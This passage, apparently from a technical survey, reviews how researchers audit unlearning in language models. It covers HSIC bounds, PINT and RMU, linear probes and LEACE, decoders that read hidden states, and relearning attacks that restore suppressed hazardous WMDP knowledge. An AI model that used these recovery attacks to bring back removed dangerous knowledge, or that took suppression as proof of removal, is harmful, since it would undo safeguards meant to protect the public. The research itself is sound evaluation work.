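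The width σ, like the threshold of a tolerance set, determines how close two states must be to count as similar. Because exact matches almost never occur, a very small σ makes every state similar only to itself, and HSIC cannot fall much. Shkabrii and colleagues observed this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Their usual rule set σ to about 100, but when σ was 10 or less, HSIC stayed within 15% of its starting value and the model forgot almost nothing.

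### The bound on memorisation

Exact Memorization, or EM, is the share of positions in the forget set at which the model's most likely token is the true next one. Let X be the true token at a random position, X̂ the predicted token and Z the state. The baseline EM⊥ is the score the same predictions would get against a true token drawn independently at random:

EM⊥ = Σ_v P(X̂ = v) · P(X = v).

If Z is independent of X, then so is X̂, which the model computes from Z, and EM equals EM⊥. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that in general

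EM − EM⊥ ≤ C · √HSIC(Z, X).

C depends on how complicated the predictions are as a function of the state, and is small when nearby states lead to the same prediction. In the proof, EM − EM⊥ is expressed as the difference between two averages of the same function, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The first average is over the real pairs of states and tokens, and the second is over pairs with the tokens drawn independently. HSIC is the squared distance between these two collections of pairs, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the bound.

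C is essential here because shrinking every state would lower HSIC without removing anything, but would also raise C. Shkabrii and colleagues calculated C for models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that it never cancelled the fall in HSIC. Like the guarantee for tolerance sets, the bound holds only until further training changes the model.

Their example comes from TOFU. The original model correctly states that an invented author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. It predicts every token in a simplified nine-token version of the answer, so EM is 1. After PINT, the model misses "florist", "game" and "developer" but still predicts words such as "was" and "a", so EM is 6/9, or about 0.67.

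That is far above EM⊥, which is about 0.01 on TOFU, so the states in this example are far from independent of the next token. They should not be fully independent, because that would remove grammar along with the fact. A model that had never learned about this family would still know that "was" is likely to follow "his mother". At high strengths, PINT mostly gives empty answers, so Shkabrii and colleagues chose a strength at which the answers overlapped with the true ones about as much as a retrained model's did. Judging how low HSIC should go also requires a retrained model for comparison, as does judging the number of merged inputs.

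### From RMU's loss to PINT's

Shkabrii and colleagues also prove that if RMU's forget loss is small, HSIC must be small too. For the similarity measure above, their inequality becomes

HSIC ≤ (p_max / σ²) · (average of ‖z_j − cu‖²),

where p_max is the share of the most common next token. The reverse does not hold, since states can be far apart and still be independent of what follows.

Only the collapse of the states matters here, because HSIC depends on the differences between them and adding the same vector to all of them leaves those differences unchanged. The shift that reduced RMU's loss by 96% for Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dov would not change their HSIC. The proof also works with the average state z̄ in place of cu, which removes the shift from the bound. The inequality applies to RMU's loss at the last layer, but RMU normally acts on an earlier one, and the layers in between can enlarge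 small differences.

The family example shows how RMU and PINT differ. If RMU drives every state to cu, the later layers receive the same input for the father as for the mother, so the model has to give both the same occupation or no answer. PINT allows different answers, and in its output the father became an actor and the mother a professor of literature. The retrained model made them a doctor and a military officer. Shkabrii and colleagues used the first question that the original model answered word for word and the retrained model could not answer, rather than picking a flattering case.

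They tested the same difference on 1,024 invented people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university subjects. They had the model forget the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their subjects. Both methods brought accuracy on occupations close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. But RMU also reduced accuracy on the subjects from 99% to 19%, a side effect expected from a collapse, while PINT kept it at 97%.

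Shkabrii and colleagues scored each method in eight settings on how much the model forgot and how much ability it kept. A score of 1 meant that the model reached the forgetting target and lost no ability. PINT averaged 0.95, and the best of six other methods averaged 0.90. On Llama-3-70B, PINT lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 53.0% to 27.6% and the MMLU score by 0.2 points. No model retrained without the hazardous material exists for WMDP, so the target was the 25% expected from guessing, although such a model might well score higher.

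In another setting, the model's original developers had added random noise to some training inputs, which left a statistical trace in the model. PINT made the trace undetectable and kept 91% of the model's ability to predict ordinary text, compared with 63% for the best alternative. The noise is unrelated to any fact in the text, so this result is evidence that PINT can remove the influence of particular training examples, as a privacy request requires.

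Shkabrii and colleagues did not test PINT against relearning. They searched for hidden answers only with linear probes on TOFU, which recovered fewer forgotten tokens after PINT than after any other method tested. The missing tests matter most for hazardous knowledge. In the WMDP experiments on Zephyr-7B, PINT changed the same parts of layers 5 to 7 as RMU did, even though its loss acts on the last layer. The weights above layer 7 did not change, so low dependence at the last layer could also come from edits in layers 5 to 7 that block access to knowledge the model still holds.

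## Probing audits: can the forgotten answer still be read from hidden states?

Shkabrii and colleagues searched for hidden answers with linear probes, a common internal test of unlearning. The tester freezes the model, records its hidden state z for many prompts, and trains a linear classifier, Wz + b, to predict a label such as birth city. For twelve cities, the classifier computes twelve scores and picks the city with the highest.

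A linear probe tests one grouping of the inputs, here by city, and can only divide the states with flat boundaries. It always gives the same answer for prompts with identical states, but it also does so for many prompts with different states, because adding any vector v with Wv = 0 to a state leaves all the scores unchanged, where W is the probe's weight matrix. With twelve cities and a state of 768 numbers, there are at least 756 independent directions of this kind, and the rest of the model may still use them. A set-based test instead checks which groupings of the inputs are preserved in the states.

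### How a probe can supply the answer itself

In the example of the four people, the never-taught model has only name codes: 1 for Ana, 2 for Ben, 3 for Cleo and 4 for Dov. Although the model has no information about cities, a probe trained on all four people puts its boundary at 2.5 and gets every city right, because the people from Rome happen to have the low codes.

Larger hidden states make it much easier for a probe to fit arbitrary labels. A linear probe on 768 numbers can fit any labels for up to 769 prompts, provided their states are affinely independent. Kaleem made GPT-2 small forget 48 people, each with six training prompts, for a total of 288. A probe could match all of these prompts to any cities the tester chose.

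Testing the probe on new wordings doesn't rule out memorisation, because a probe that has memorised Ana's name will recognise it in a new sentence. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task in 2019. The tester assigns each person a random city and trains the same probe on these false labels. Any success on new wordings must then come from memorisation, so only the probe's extra accuracy on the true labels is evidence about the model.

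Another control prevents this memorisation. Kaleem divided the people into four groups and scored each group with a probe trained only on the other three, so no probe had seen any prompt about the people it scored. On Qwen3-0.6B, these probes identified the right city for 10% of the forgotten people in the never-taught model, close to the 8.3% expected by chance, so training the probes added almost no accuracy by itself. The probes scored 11% to 17% on models unlearned with NPO and 10% on one unlearned with RMU, though these models relearned the facts much faster than the never-taught one.

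Keeping people separate means the probe can find Ana's city only if the model encodes "Rome" in a similar way for Ana and for other people, so it would miss a fact stored in a form peculiar to her. It also doesn't rule out coincidences. Suppose we test the never-taught model of the example by leaving out one person at a time and putting the boundary midway between the remaining groups. The probe gets Ana and Dov right, while Ben and Cleo fall exactly on the boundary. If a tie counts as half, the score is 3/4 even with no information about cities. The tester therefore still needs a retrained model for comparison.

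### Erasing everything a linear probe can find

*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for removing a concept from hidden states so that no linear probe can detect it. The formula relies on a theorem that hidden states give a linear predictor no advantage if and only if the average state is the same for every class.

One direction of the proof is short. If the loss is convex, as the usual ones are, replacing each state with its class average cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If all the class averages are equal, the predictor then receives the same vector every time and can do no better than a constant prediction.

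To make the averages equal while moving the states as little as possible, LEACE computes

r(x) = x − M⁺QM(x − μ).

Here μ is the average state, M rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, M⁺ reverses the rescaling, and Q projects onto the directions that correlate with the label. For k classes, this removes at most k − 1 directions, so at most 11 for twelve cities. Belrose and colleagues erased information about 18 parts of speech from the states of BERT, an older language model, by removing 17 dimensions. An earlier method removed 360 dimensions and still left some information that a linear probe could read.

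For the four people in the taught model, the formula reduces to r(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂/2, 0). The table compares this formula with setting the city code to zero.

| Person | City | Taught | City code set to zero | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Rome | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Ben | Rome | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Cleo | Oslo | (3, −2) | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Dov | Oslo | (4, −2) | (4, 0) | (3, 0) |

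The average taught state is (1.5, 2) for Rome and (3.5, −2) for Oslo. LEACE removes the direction between them, so any two vectors that differ by a multiple of (1, −2) become identical. Ana's state becomes identical to Cleo's, and Ben's to Dov's. Both cities now have the average (2.5, 0). Each identical pair contains one person from each city, so no reader of any kind can beat 50%.

Setting the city code to zero gives the hidden states of a model that was never taught the cities. A probe can still predict the cities from these states because the name codes happen to correlate with them. LEACE removes that correlation too, but doing so makes Ana indistinguishable from Cleo. Linear erasure can therefore remove more information than retraining would, so a model that matches the retrained reference may fail a test for linear erasure.

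The exact mergers depend on the example's symmetry. In a real model, the states of two prompts about different people differ in hundreds of directions, and LEACE would remove at most 11, so they would almost certainly stay distinct. All inputs would have the same value only along the removed directions.

Nonlinear traces can survive LEACE. Suppose a state is a single number, and three people from Rome have the values 0, 0 and 3 while three from Oslo all have 1. Both groups average 1, so LEACE changes nothing, and a linear probe trained in the usual way learns to ignore the state. But a nonlinear probe that checks whether the value is close to 1 identifies the city correctly for all six people.

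Even a linear score can carry information here. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't guarantee a chance result on AUROC. This standard measure for probes is the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, so chance is 0.5. The people from Oslo have the higher value in six of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Belrose and colleagues suspect that nobody can hide a concept from every nonlinear reader without damaging the rest of the state, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

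LEACE also leaves the model's weights alone. The layers below still compute the city, so anyone who deletes the projection gets it back. Belrose and colleagues extended the method to every layer, fitting each projection after applying the previous ones. Erasing parts of speech this way raised LLaMA-7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. They call for tests on much narrower concepts. For unlearning, even "birth city" would be too broad, because erasing it would also remove the birthplaces of people in the retain set.

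### Splitting information into removed and residual parts

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used linear probes to estimate how much unlearning removes. Their label Y is whether a question belongs to the forget set, and not its answer. If B is the original model's last hidden state for the question and U is the unlearned model's, then

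I(Y; B) = removed information + residual information.

The residual part is the information about Y found in both B and U, and the removed part is the information found only in B. Estimating the residual involves training one probe on B and another on U, penalising disagreement between them, and subtracting their average loss from the uncertainty about Y. Because the probes are linear, the estimate avoids the problem that Shannon information is the same for every model.

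The experiments covered Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TOFU and on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter material. The table gives the results for Llama on TOFU, in bits, with the sum added. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, and SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

| Method | Removed | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
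| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained model | not given | 0.002 | |

The comparison with a retrained model is a strength of this audit, but its estimates are inconsistent. The two parts should add up to the information in the original model, which does not depend on the unlearning method applied afterwards. Their sum ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits across methods, so some of the apparent difference between methods must come from estimation error.

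It is also unclear what the probes detect. The original model was trained on the forgotten and retained authors in the same way, so the main difference between them is their names. A probe could memorise the forgotten authors' names from some questions and recognise them in others. Goel and colleagues don't describe a control task or a split that keeps each author's questions together. But if the probes relied on names, they should also have worked on the retrained model, which can encode names just as well. Goel and colleagues take its score of 0.002 bits as validation of their measure, but don't explain why names didn't help the probes there.

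These probes only output "forget" or "retain", so they can't supply a forgotten answer, and residual bits don't show that any particular fact survives. There is some indirect evidence that residual bits matter. For Llama models, they correlated with the success of two attacks, at 0.60 for further training and 0.45 for removing a direction from the hidden states. The correlations for a test based on outputs were lower, at 0.41 and 0.24. However, RMU has the lowest residual of the five methods, and Łucki and colleagues recovered more hazardous knowledge from RMU than from NPO with the same two kinds of attack. The benchmarks differ, but a low residual is not enough to call a model safe.

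### Comparing states without a trained reader

RULER's rank score, described earlier, needs no retrained network. Cosma and Finke also define a measure that does, and that involves no trained reader. For each record, they calculate the cosine similarity between its last hidden state in the unlearned network and its state in a retrained one. Then

M₂ = (mean similarity for forgotten records) − (median similarity for retained records).

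A value of zero means that the unlearned network matches the retrained one as closely on forgotten records as on retained ones.

Most of the experiments used small networks trained on ten tables of data, such as medical or financial records. Cosma and Finke removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the records with four unlearning methods, all of which passed the usual output checks on average. M₂ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and removal rate and statistically significant in 10, but the gaps were tiny, between −0.0008 and −0.0047.

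The result also depends heavily on the set-up. In a simpler analysis, all 12 gaps were significant, but using the mean similarity for retained records instead of the median left only three significant and reversed the sign of five. When Cosma and Finke trained the networks on small batches instead of the full dataset at each step, M₂ became positive for three of the four methods. Cosine similarity changes when a network's states rotate, so the original and retrained networks must start from the same random weights and train in closely matched ways.

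Cosma and Finke interpret a negative M₂ as leftover memory. But they also found that unlearning, on average, moved the forgotten records' states further from the retrained network's than they were before. So some of the gap is probably damage from unlearning, and a method that collapsed all the forgotten records to an arbitrary point could also get a negative score.

The largest effects came from a network trained to classify gender in 4,324 photographs of 158 people, where the forget set contained every photograph of certain people. With 1% of the photographs in the forget set, the rank score was 0.94 before unlearning, against a target of 0.50. Across the three forget-set sizes, it was still between 0.70 and 0.91 after gradient ascent or fine-tuning. These scores look like memorization of individual faces, but they also need to be compared with those of a retrained network, because a rank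 above 0.50 can reflect the structure of the data. On the tabular datasets, retrained networks had much the same ranks as unlearned ones.

### Decoders that write out the answer

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained decoders that produce whole answers from the hidden states at each layer, whereas a linear probe chooses from a fixed list of labels.

They look below the output because of a theorem about a model's last step, which turns the final state R into a score for every token, WR + b. Moving the state along a direction v changes the scores by a multiple of Wv. If all the entries of Wv are equal, every score changes by the same amount and the probabilities stay the same, so the state can carry Ana's city along v without affecting the output. If the entries are only within ε of a common value, the output reveals at most ε² · Var(μ_S) nats about the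 answer S beyond what the prompt reveals, where μ_S is the average position along v for that answer. Their lower bound on the information in the state doesn't depend on W. The decoders were meant to show that this kind of suppression, which the theorem proves possible, actually happens.

Each decoder starts as a copy of the model's output matrix. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained the decoders on 80% of the forget set's questions and answers and tested them on the other 20%. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the decoders recovered forgotten content from several layers of models that appeared, from their outputs, to have forgotten it. On the WMDP biology questions, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score of three methods (31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO), but the decoders recovered the most forgotten content from its models.

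In one example, models were asked what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. Models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and a third method answered 2004, 2000 and 2001, but a decoder at layer 28 output "2005" for all three. This may not be a trace of the forgotten news article, because the model could have learned elsewhere that the couple entered a civil partnership in 2005.

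The decoders are powerful enough to produce some answers without reading them from the hidden states. For Llama-3.2-1B, the model tested on TOFU, the output matrix contains about 263 million numbers. The TOFU forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors, so an ordinary random split would put about 16 of each author's 20 questions in the training set. From these, a decoder could learn an author's country, genre or family background, and use it to answer the remaining four. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't describe a split by author.

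Training the same decoders on a retrained model would show how much they can learn without the model's memory. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the unlearned models only with the original, which shows how much a decoder recovers when nothing has been forgotten. Their results are good evidence that the models' outputs understate what a trained decoder can produce, but they don't establish how much of that information the models retained.

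*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) found less of the forgotten knowledge in models unlearned with the same methods. Its readout detects answers that a model conceals because of a prompt or its training, but after RMU or NPO, the signal fell to the level seen for facts the model had never known. According to the paper, light further training can still bring some of the knowledge back.

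Reisizadeh and colleagues also turned their audit into an unlearning method, PARS, which rewards the model for raising the decoders' loss. On TOFU, PARS reduced the score for correct answers to 13.0, compared with 18.6 for NPO and 26.7 for the original model. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that PARS forgets perfectly. PARS also overshot on a measure of how familiar a text is to the model, scoring −104.6, compared with −1.8 for the original model and between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other methods. Anyone who can read the model's probabilities could probably use such low scores to identify the forgotten authors. Because PARS trains against one type of decoder, an auditor should test it with another.

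### Disturbing the name instead of training a reader

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, change the hidden states and watch the output instead of training a probe. They add random noise to the embeddings of a name such as "Harry Potter", so that the model can't recognise it properly. At each layer, they take the state for the normal prompt, subtract the average state for several noisy versions, and add the difference back while the model writes its answer.

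The clearest recovery came from Llama-3-8B after gradient ascent on 30 well-known people. The intervention raised the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.274 to 0.538, compared with 0.794 for the original model. The intervention contains no answers, so it can't have supplied them. But the main results include no retrained model, and some of the unlearning had failed before the audit began. After NPO on ten people, for example, the overlap was already 0.868, higher than the original model's. On TOFU, the intervention often added little, raising the overlap for one NPO model from 0.128 to 0.142.

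*The Geometry of Ignorance* also removes names, but it measures the hidden states without changing the output. For each question, it subtracts the state for an anonymous version from the state for the real one, then checks whether the differences point in similar directions across questions. In ten language models, the differences aligned for Harry Potter but scattered for the invented authors in TOFU, which serve as examples of the unknown in place of a retrained model. Ignorance may not be the only cause of the scatter, because the 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors, with only 20 questions each, while the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world.

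### What sets of inputs would add to a probe

A test based on tolerance sets doesn't require choosing a label in advance. The members of the set around Ana's state might share a profession, a country, or only the fact that someone asked the developer to forget them. InversionView's trained decoder also can't supply the answer itself, because it only suggests inputs.

Sets can also detect nonlinear traces. In the example with the values 0, 0 and 3 for Rome and 1, 1 and 1 for Oslo, a trained linear probe finds nothing, but with a threshold of 0.5, every tolerance set with more than one person contains people from only one city.

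Conversely, a probe can detect a faint linear trace that a set-based test misses. In the earlier example with a coordinate of +0.05 for Rome and −0.05 for Oslo, a threshold of 0.1 puts everyone in the same set, but a probe can learn to read the city from the coordinate's sign. A probe also learns to ignore prompt differences unrelated to the city. A set-based test can do this only if the tester gives some directions more weight, and choosing them by their connection with birth cities requires the label that the test was meant to avoid.

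Both approaches also depend on which hidden states the tester examines. In the stag party example, the correct year was readable at layer 28 but missing from the output after layer 31, so a test of the final state alone could have missed it. A set-based test also depends on the sampled inputs. If nobody else on the list is from Rome, the test can't show that Ana's state encodes Rome.

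## Relearning attacks: how fast does the knowledge return?

In a relearning attack, the tester briefly trains the unlearned model, then measures how much of the forgotten knowledge comes back. This training changes the model's weights, whereas probes and tests based on sets of inputs leave them fixed. Golatkar and colleagues used relearning time as a measure in their early work on unlearning, and many researchers have used it since.

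The simplest relearning attack trains the unlearned model on the forget set and tests it on the same material. *BLADE* (2026) reports that two recent unlearning methods did worse after one pass through the forget set. But a model that had never known the facts would also learn some of them this way, so the result doesn't show that any knowledge survived unlearning.

A better test is to train the model on some of the forgotten facts and ask it about others. In the example of the four people, one suppressed model still computes everyone's city code but sets it to zero at the top. If a tester trains this model on the birthplaces of Ana and Dov, the quickest way to fit them is to stop zeroing the city code, which also brings back the birthplaces of Ben and Cleo. If nobody could have worked those out from the training facts, the weights must have held them all along.

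A set-based test shows which inputs the model can distinguish now, while a relearning attack tests how the model could change after a few more training steps, so their results can differ. In the collapsed model, a set-based test finds no information about anyone's city at the layer where all four people share a state, but brief training might still separate them again. A successful attack, however, doesn't show where in the network the knowledge was.

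### Training on one part and testing on the rest

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. Removal is complete if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, unlearning should have produced the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. Unlike the mutual information between hidden states and answers, which was the same for every model, this quantity treats the fact itself as variable, so a model that never encountered the fact scores zero.

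Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that are independent of one another, meaning that nobody could guess one from the rest, and split them at random into a training part T and a test part V. They unlearn both parts, retrain the model on T and measure its accuracy on V. Most of their experiments use Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. Their measure is

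recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining).

The unlearning used plain sentences, but the retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. Since the original model gets the same retraining, practice with the question format should help both the original and unlearned models.

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested: RMU, gradient difference and training on incorrect answers. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, the level of guessing, retraining restored much of the accuracy on the years the model was meant to forget.

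The results were different for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery was again high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. The attack had succeeded on an earlier version of this dataset, which contained a few duplicate names with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger corrected the mistake after a reviewer asked about duplicates.

They also checked that the attack can find knowledge known to be present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the upper half, so the lower layers kept everything they had learned. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

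The 88% figure describes methods from 2024. Xiao and colleagues used the same design in 2026. On questions about event years, the original model scored 68.4%. RMU lowered this to 33.0%, and retraining brought it back to 64.3%. The combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU lowered accuracy to 25.9% with little loss of general knowledge, and retraining raised it to only 30.9%. Some current methods therefore resist this attack much better than those Deeb and Roger tested.

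### What would a never-taught model have learned?

Raw recovery can mislead when the facts aren't independent. Suppose a tester trains the never-taught model from the earlier example on Ana and Dov. Like the probe in that example, the model can separate the cities by name code, so its accuracy on Ben and Cleo rises from 50% to 100%, although it hadn't learned anyone's birthplace before this training.

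The remedy is to run the same attack on a never-taught model. Let A_U(b) be the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after an amount b of training, and A_N(b) the never-taught model's. One way to define the relearning gain is

G(b) = [A_U(b) − A_U(0)] − [A_N(b) − A_N(0)].

The following figures are invented. In the first case the names hint at the city, and in the second they don't.

| Facts | Unlearned model | Never-taught model | Raw gain | Relearning gain |
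|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cities, names give hints | 50% → 80% | 50% → 78% | 30 points | 2 points |
| Twelve cities, no hints | 8% → 30% | 8% → 9% | 22 points | 21 points |

The first model looks worse by raw gain, but almost all its improvement is ordinary learning, whereas the second model has recovered facts that the training could not have taught it.

A small gain doesn't prove removal either. In the example with Ana and Dov, the suppressed model and the never-taught model both rise from 50% to 100%, so the gain is zero even though the suppressed model still stores the birthplaces. The test needs facts that a never-taught model can't work out.

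The gain can also be too high if unlearning has pushed accuracy below the level of random guessing, because returning to that level then counts as recovery. A tester should therefore also report the final difference, A_U(b) − A_N(b). Dividing it by A_O(b) − A_N(b), where A_O is the original model's accuracy after the same training, gives a score of 0 if the unlearned model matches the never-taught model and 1 if it matches the original.

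This correction changes the interpretation of the birthday result. When Deeb and Roger ran their attack on a model that had never learned the birthdays, its best accuracy was 31.2%. Assuming the original model scored about 98%, a recovery rate of 35% corresponds to an accuracy of about 34%, which is only three points above the control and less than 0.05 on the corrected scale. The two methods may therefore have removed nearly everything this attack could detect.

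With a control, we can also interpret attacks that train on the forget set itself. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses the invented authors in TOFU to compare relearning in several unlearned models and a retrained one. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO regained the answers quickly. The paper's own method slowed relearning, but the retrained model was the most resistant to it.

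Invented facts make the control easy to produce, because researchers can skip the fine-tuning that teaches them. But Deeb and Roger's results suggest that some methods remove fine-tuned facts more easily than facts learned in pretraining. Success on invented facts may therefore overstate how well a method would work on the knowledge developers most want to remove.

### Recovery from loosely related text

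An attacker may not have any of the forgotten facts to train on. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether training on related text could restore them. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, forget ten TOFU authors, then retrained it on material that left out one chosen book by each author. When asked to complete a list of one author's books, the unlearned model produced the made-up title "Tensor Law". After retraining on questions that mentioned only a different book by that author, it gave the missing title correctly.

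In a second experiment, the researchers made Llama-2-7b forget Harry Potter material, then retrained it on excerpts without the words "Hermione" or "Granger". The model could then name the character again. It had almost certainly seen the name in pretraining, so it may have retained the name from there rather than from the unlearned material. Retraining on general public articles also brought back hazardous answers in models unlearned for WMDP, although the articles did not contain the answers to the test questions.

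In the first two experiments, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been light, and less often as unlearning went further. Longer attacks weren't always better, since the success rate on TOFU fell after about 40 training steps.

The topic of such text may matter less than first reported. In BLUR, a benchmark for these attacks, text on the same topic worked best. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the BLUR models trained for one pass over datasets of different sizes, so they received different numbers of updates. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as text about the books.

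One experiment on TOFU compared two sets of training questions for recovering authors' full names. The first set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, so it shared the target questions' wording but not the people. The second set consistently recovered more. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set recovered nothing, but a few updates on the second brought back forgotten names.

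Unlearning seems to have partly suppressed a form of question rather than facts about particular people. Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the forget questions in varied forms before unlearning. They also found that, in the unlearned model, the hidden states of similarly worded questions lay closer to those of the target questions. They did not test tolerance sets, but a set around a forgotten question could likewise fill up with similarly worded questions about other people. A tester might then mistake the shared wording for evidence that the model had forgotten those people.

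### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) classifies forgetting by whether brief retraining restores performance on the forgotten material and whether unlearning also ruins performance on retained material. Most unlearning in its experiments was reversible, with or without wider damage. Unlearning strong enough to be irreversible usually destroyed the model's other abilities too.

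Their main experiments used gradient ascent and related methods on Yi-6B, a language model, with scientific abstracts and computer code as the forget set. After 100 successive unlearning requests at the lowest learning rate, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 16.8%, and retraining on that set raised it to 80.8%. At ten times that learning rate, accuracy fell to zero and recovered only to 2.1% after retraining, but the model could no longer handle retained text either.

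The next table shows how recovery depends on the training data, for a model whose accuracy on the forget set had fallen to zero. The amounts of data are percentages of the forget set's size.

| Amount of data | Forget set | Retained text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

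These figures don't measure how much of the recovery is specific to the forgotten texts. A competent model could probably predict much of a scientific abstract it wasn't trained on, and gradient ascent had damaged this model's general abilities. Training on unrelated text might have repaired those abilities without restoring any memory of the forget set. A model retrained without the forget set would show what accuracy to expect from general ability alone.

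Xu and colleagues also looked for signs in the hidden states that would predict recovery. Their summary measure is the mean PCA distance,

(1/L) · Σ_l √(a_l² + b_l²),

where L is the number of layers, and a_l and b_l describe how far the average hidden state at layer l has moved along the two directions in which the original model's states varied most. In their main experiments with gradient ascent, small distances went with good recovery and very large ones with permanent damage.

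But this measure captures only how far the average moves, so it can't detect a collapse. The earlier shift of all four people by (6.5, 9) gives a distance of 11.1 for that layer without merging anyone. If all four are instead moved to their average state, (2.5, 0), they merge completely but the distance is zero.

The measure also works poorly for comparing methods. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model unlearned by gradient ascent had a distance of 2.56, and its accuracy recovered from zero to 77.2%. A model unlearned with NPO had a smaller distance, 1.26, but its accuracy recovered less, from 20.6% to 43.6%.

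Another of their measures, centred kernel alignment, is closer to a set-based test. It compares the similarities between inputs in one model with those in another and ignores any shift common to all inputs. In the experiments with successive requests, it stayed high or recovered when forgetting was reversible, but stayed low when the damage was permanent. But it can miss small differences between inputs.

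In a few settings, Xu and colleagues found forgetting that seemed targeted and irreversible. With a method that updates only the most influential weights, accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8% and rose to only 31.5% after training on unrelated text. Accuracy on retained text also fell by 14 points. This experiment did not include retraining on any of the forget set, the source that worked best in the table, so an attacker who has some of that data might still be able to reverse the forgetting.

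### Models that never saw the material

The natural control for hazardous knowledge from pretraining is a model whose developers filtered that material out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained such models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter discarded documents with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models kept their general abilities.

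O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a method that redirects a model's hidden states on harmful text, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This comparison distinguishes suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge especially well, because Wikipedia text can remove a block on hazardous knowledge but teaches almost none of it.

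Resisting 10,000 training steps is still limited protection. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues say that an attacker who can train for 100 steps can probably train for thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing time. The filtered models could also answer questions correctly when given a passage that contained the answer.

In the follow-up *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) used filtered models as the control for a relearning test. They took medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most strongly medical documents from the training data. Some models also received RMU after the filtered pretraining, and others received occasional gradient ascent steps on medical documents during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict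 such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives these token counts in millions.

| Parameters | Filtered only | Filtered, then RMU | Gradient ascent during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the model trained with gradient ascent during pretraining needed 20 times as much medical text to learn medicine as the model trained with filtering alone. Some of the difference may come from medical knowledge the filtered model already had, because filters miss some medical text. But such a large gap suggests that gradient ascent also made medicine harder to learn. If so, a model that relearns more slowly than a never-taught one doesn't necessarily know less.

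The filtered models in this study caught up after about 100,000 tokens, whereas those of O'Brien and colleagues resisted hundreds of millions. The results are hard to compare because the studies measure different things. A model can quickly improve at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, but answering questions about biological threats requires particular facts. The models and filters also differ, so neither number is a general estimate of how long filtering protects a model.

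### Distilling the unlearned model

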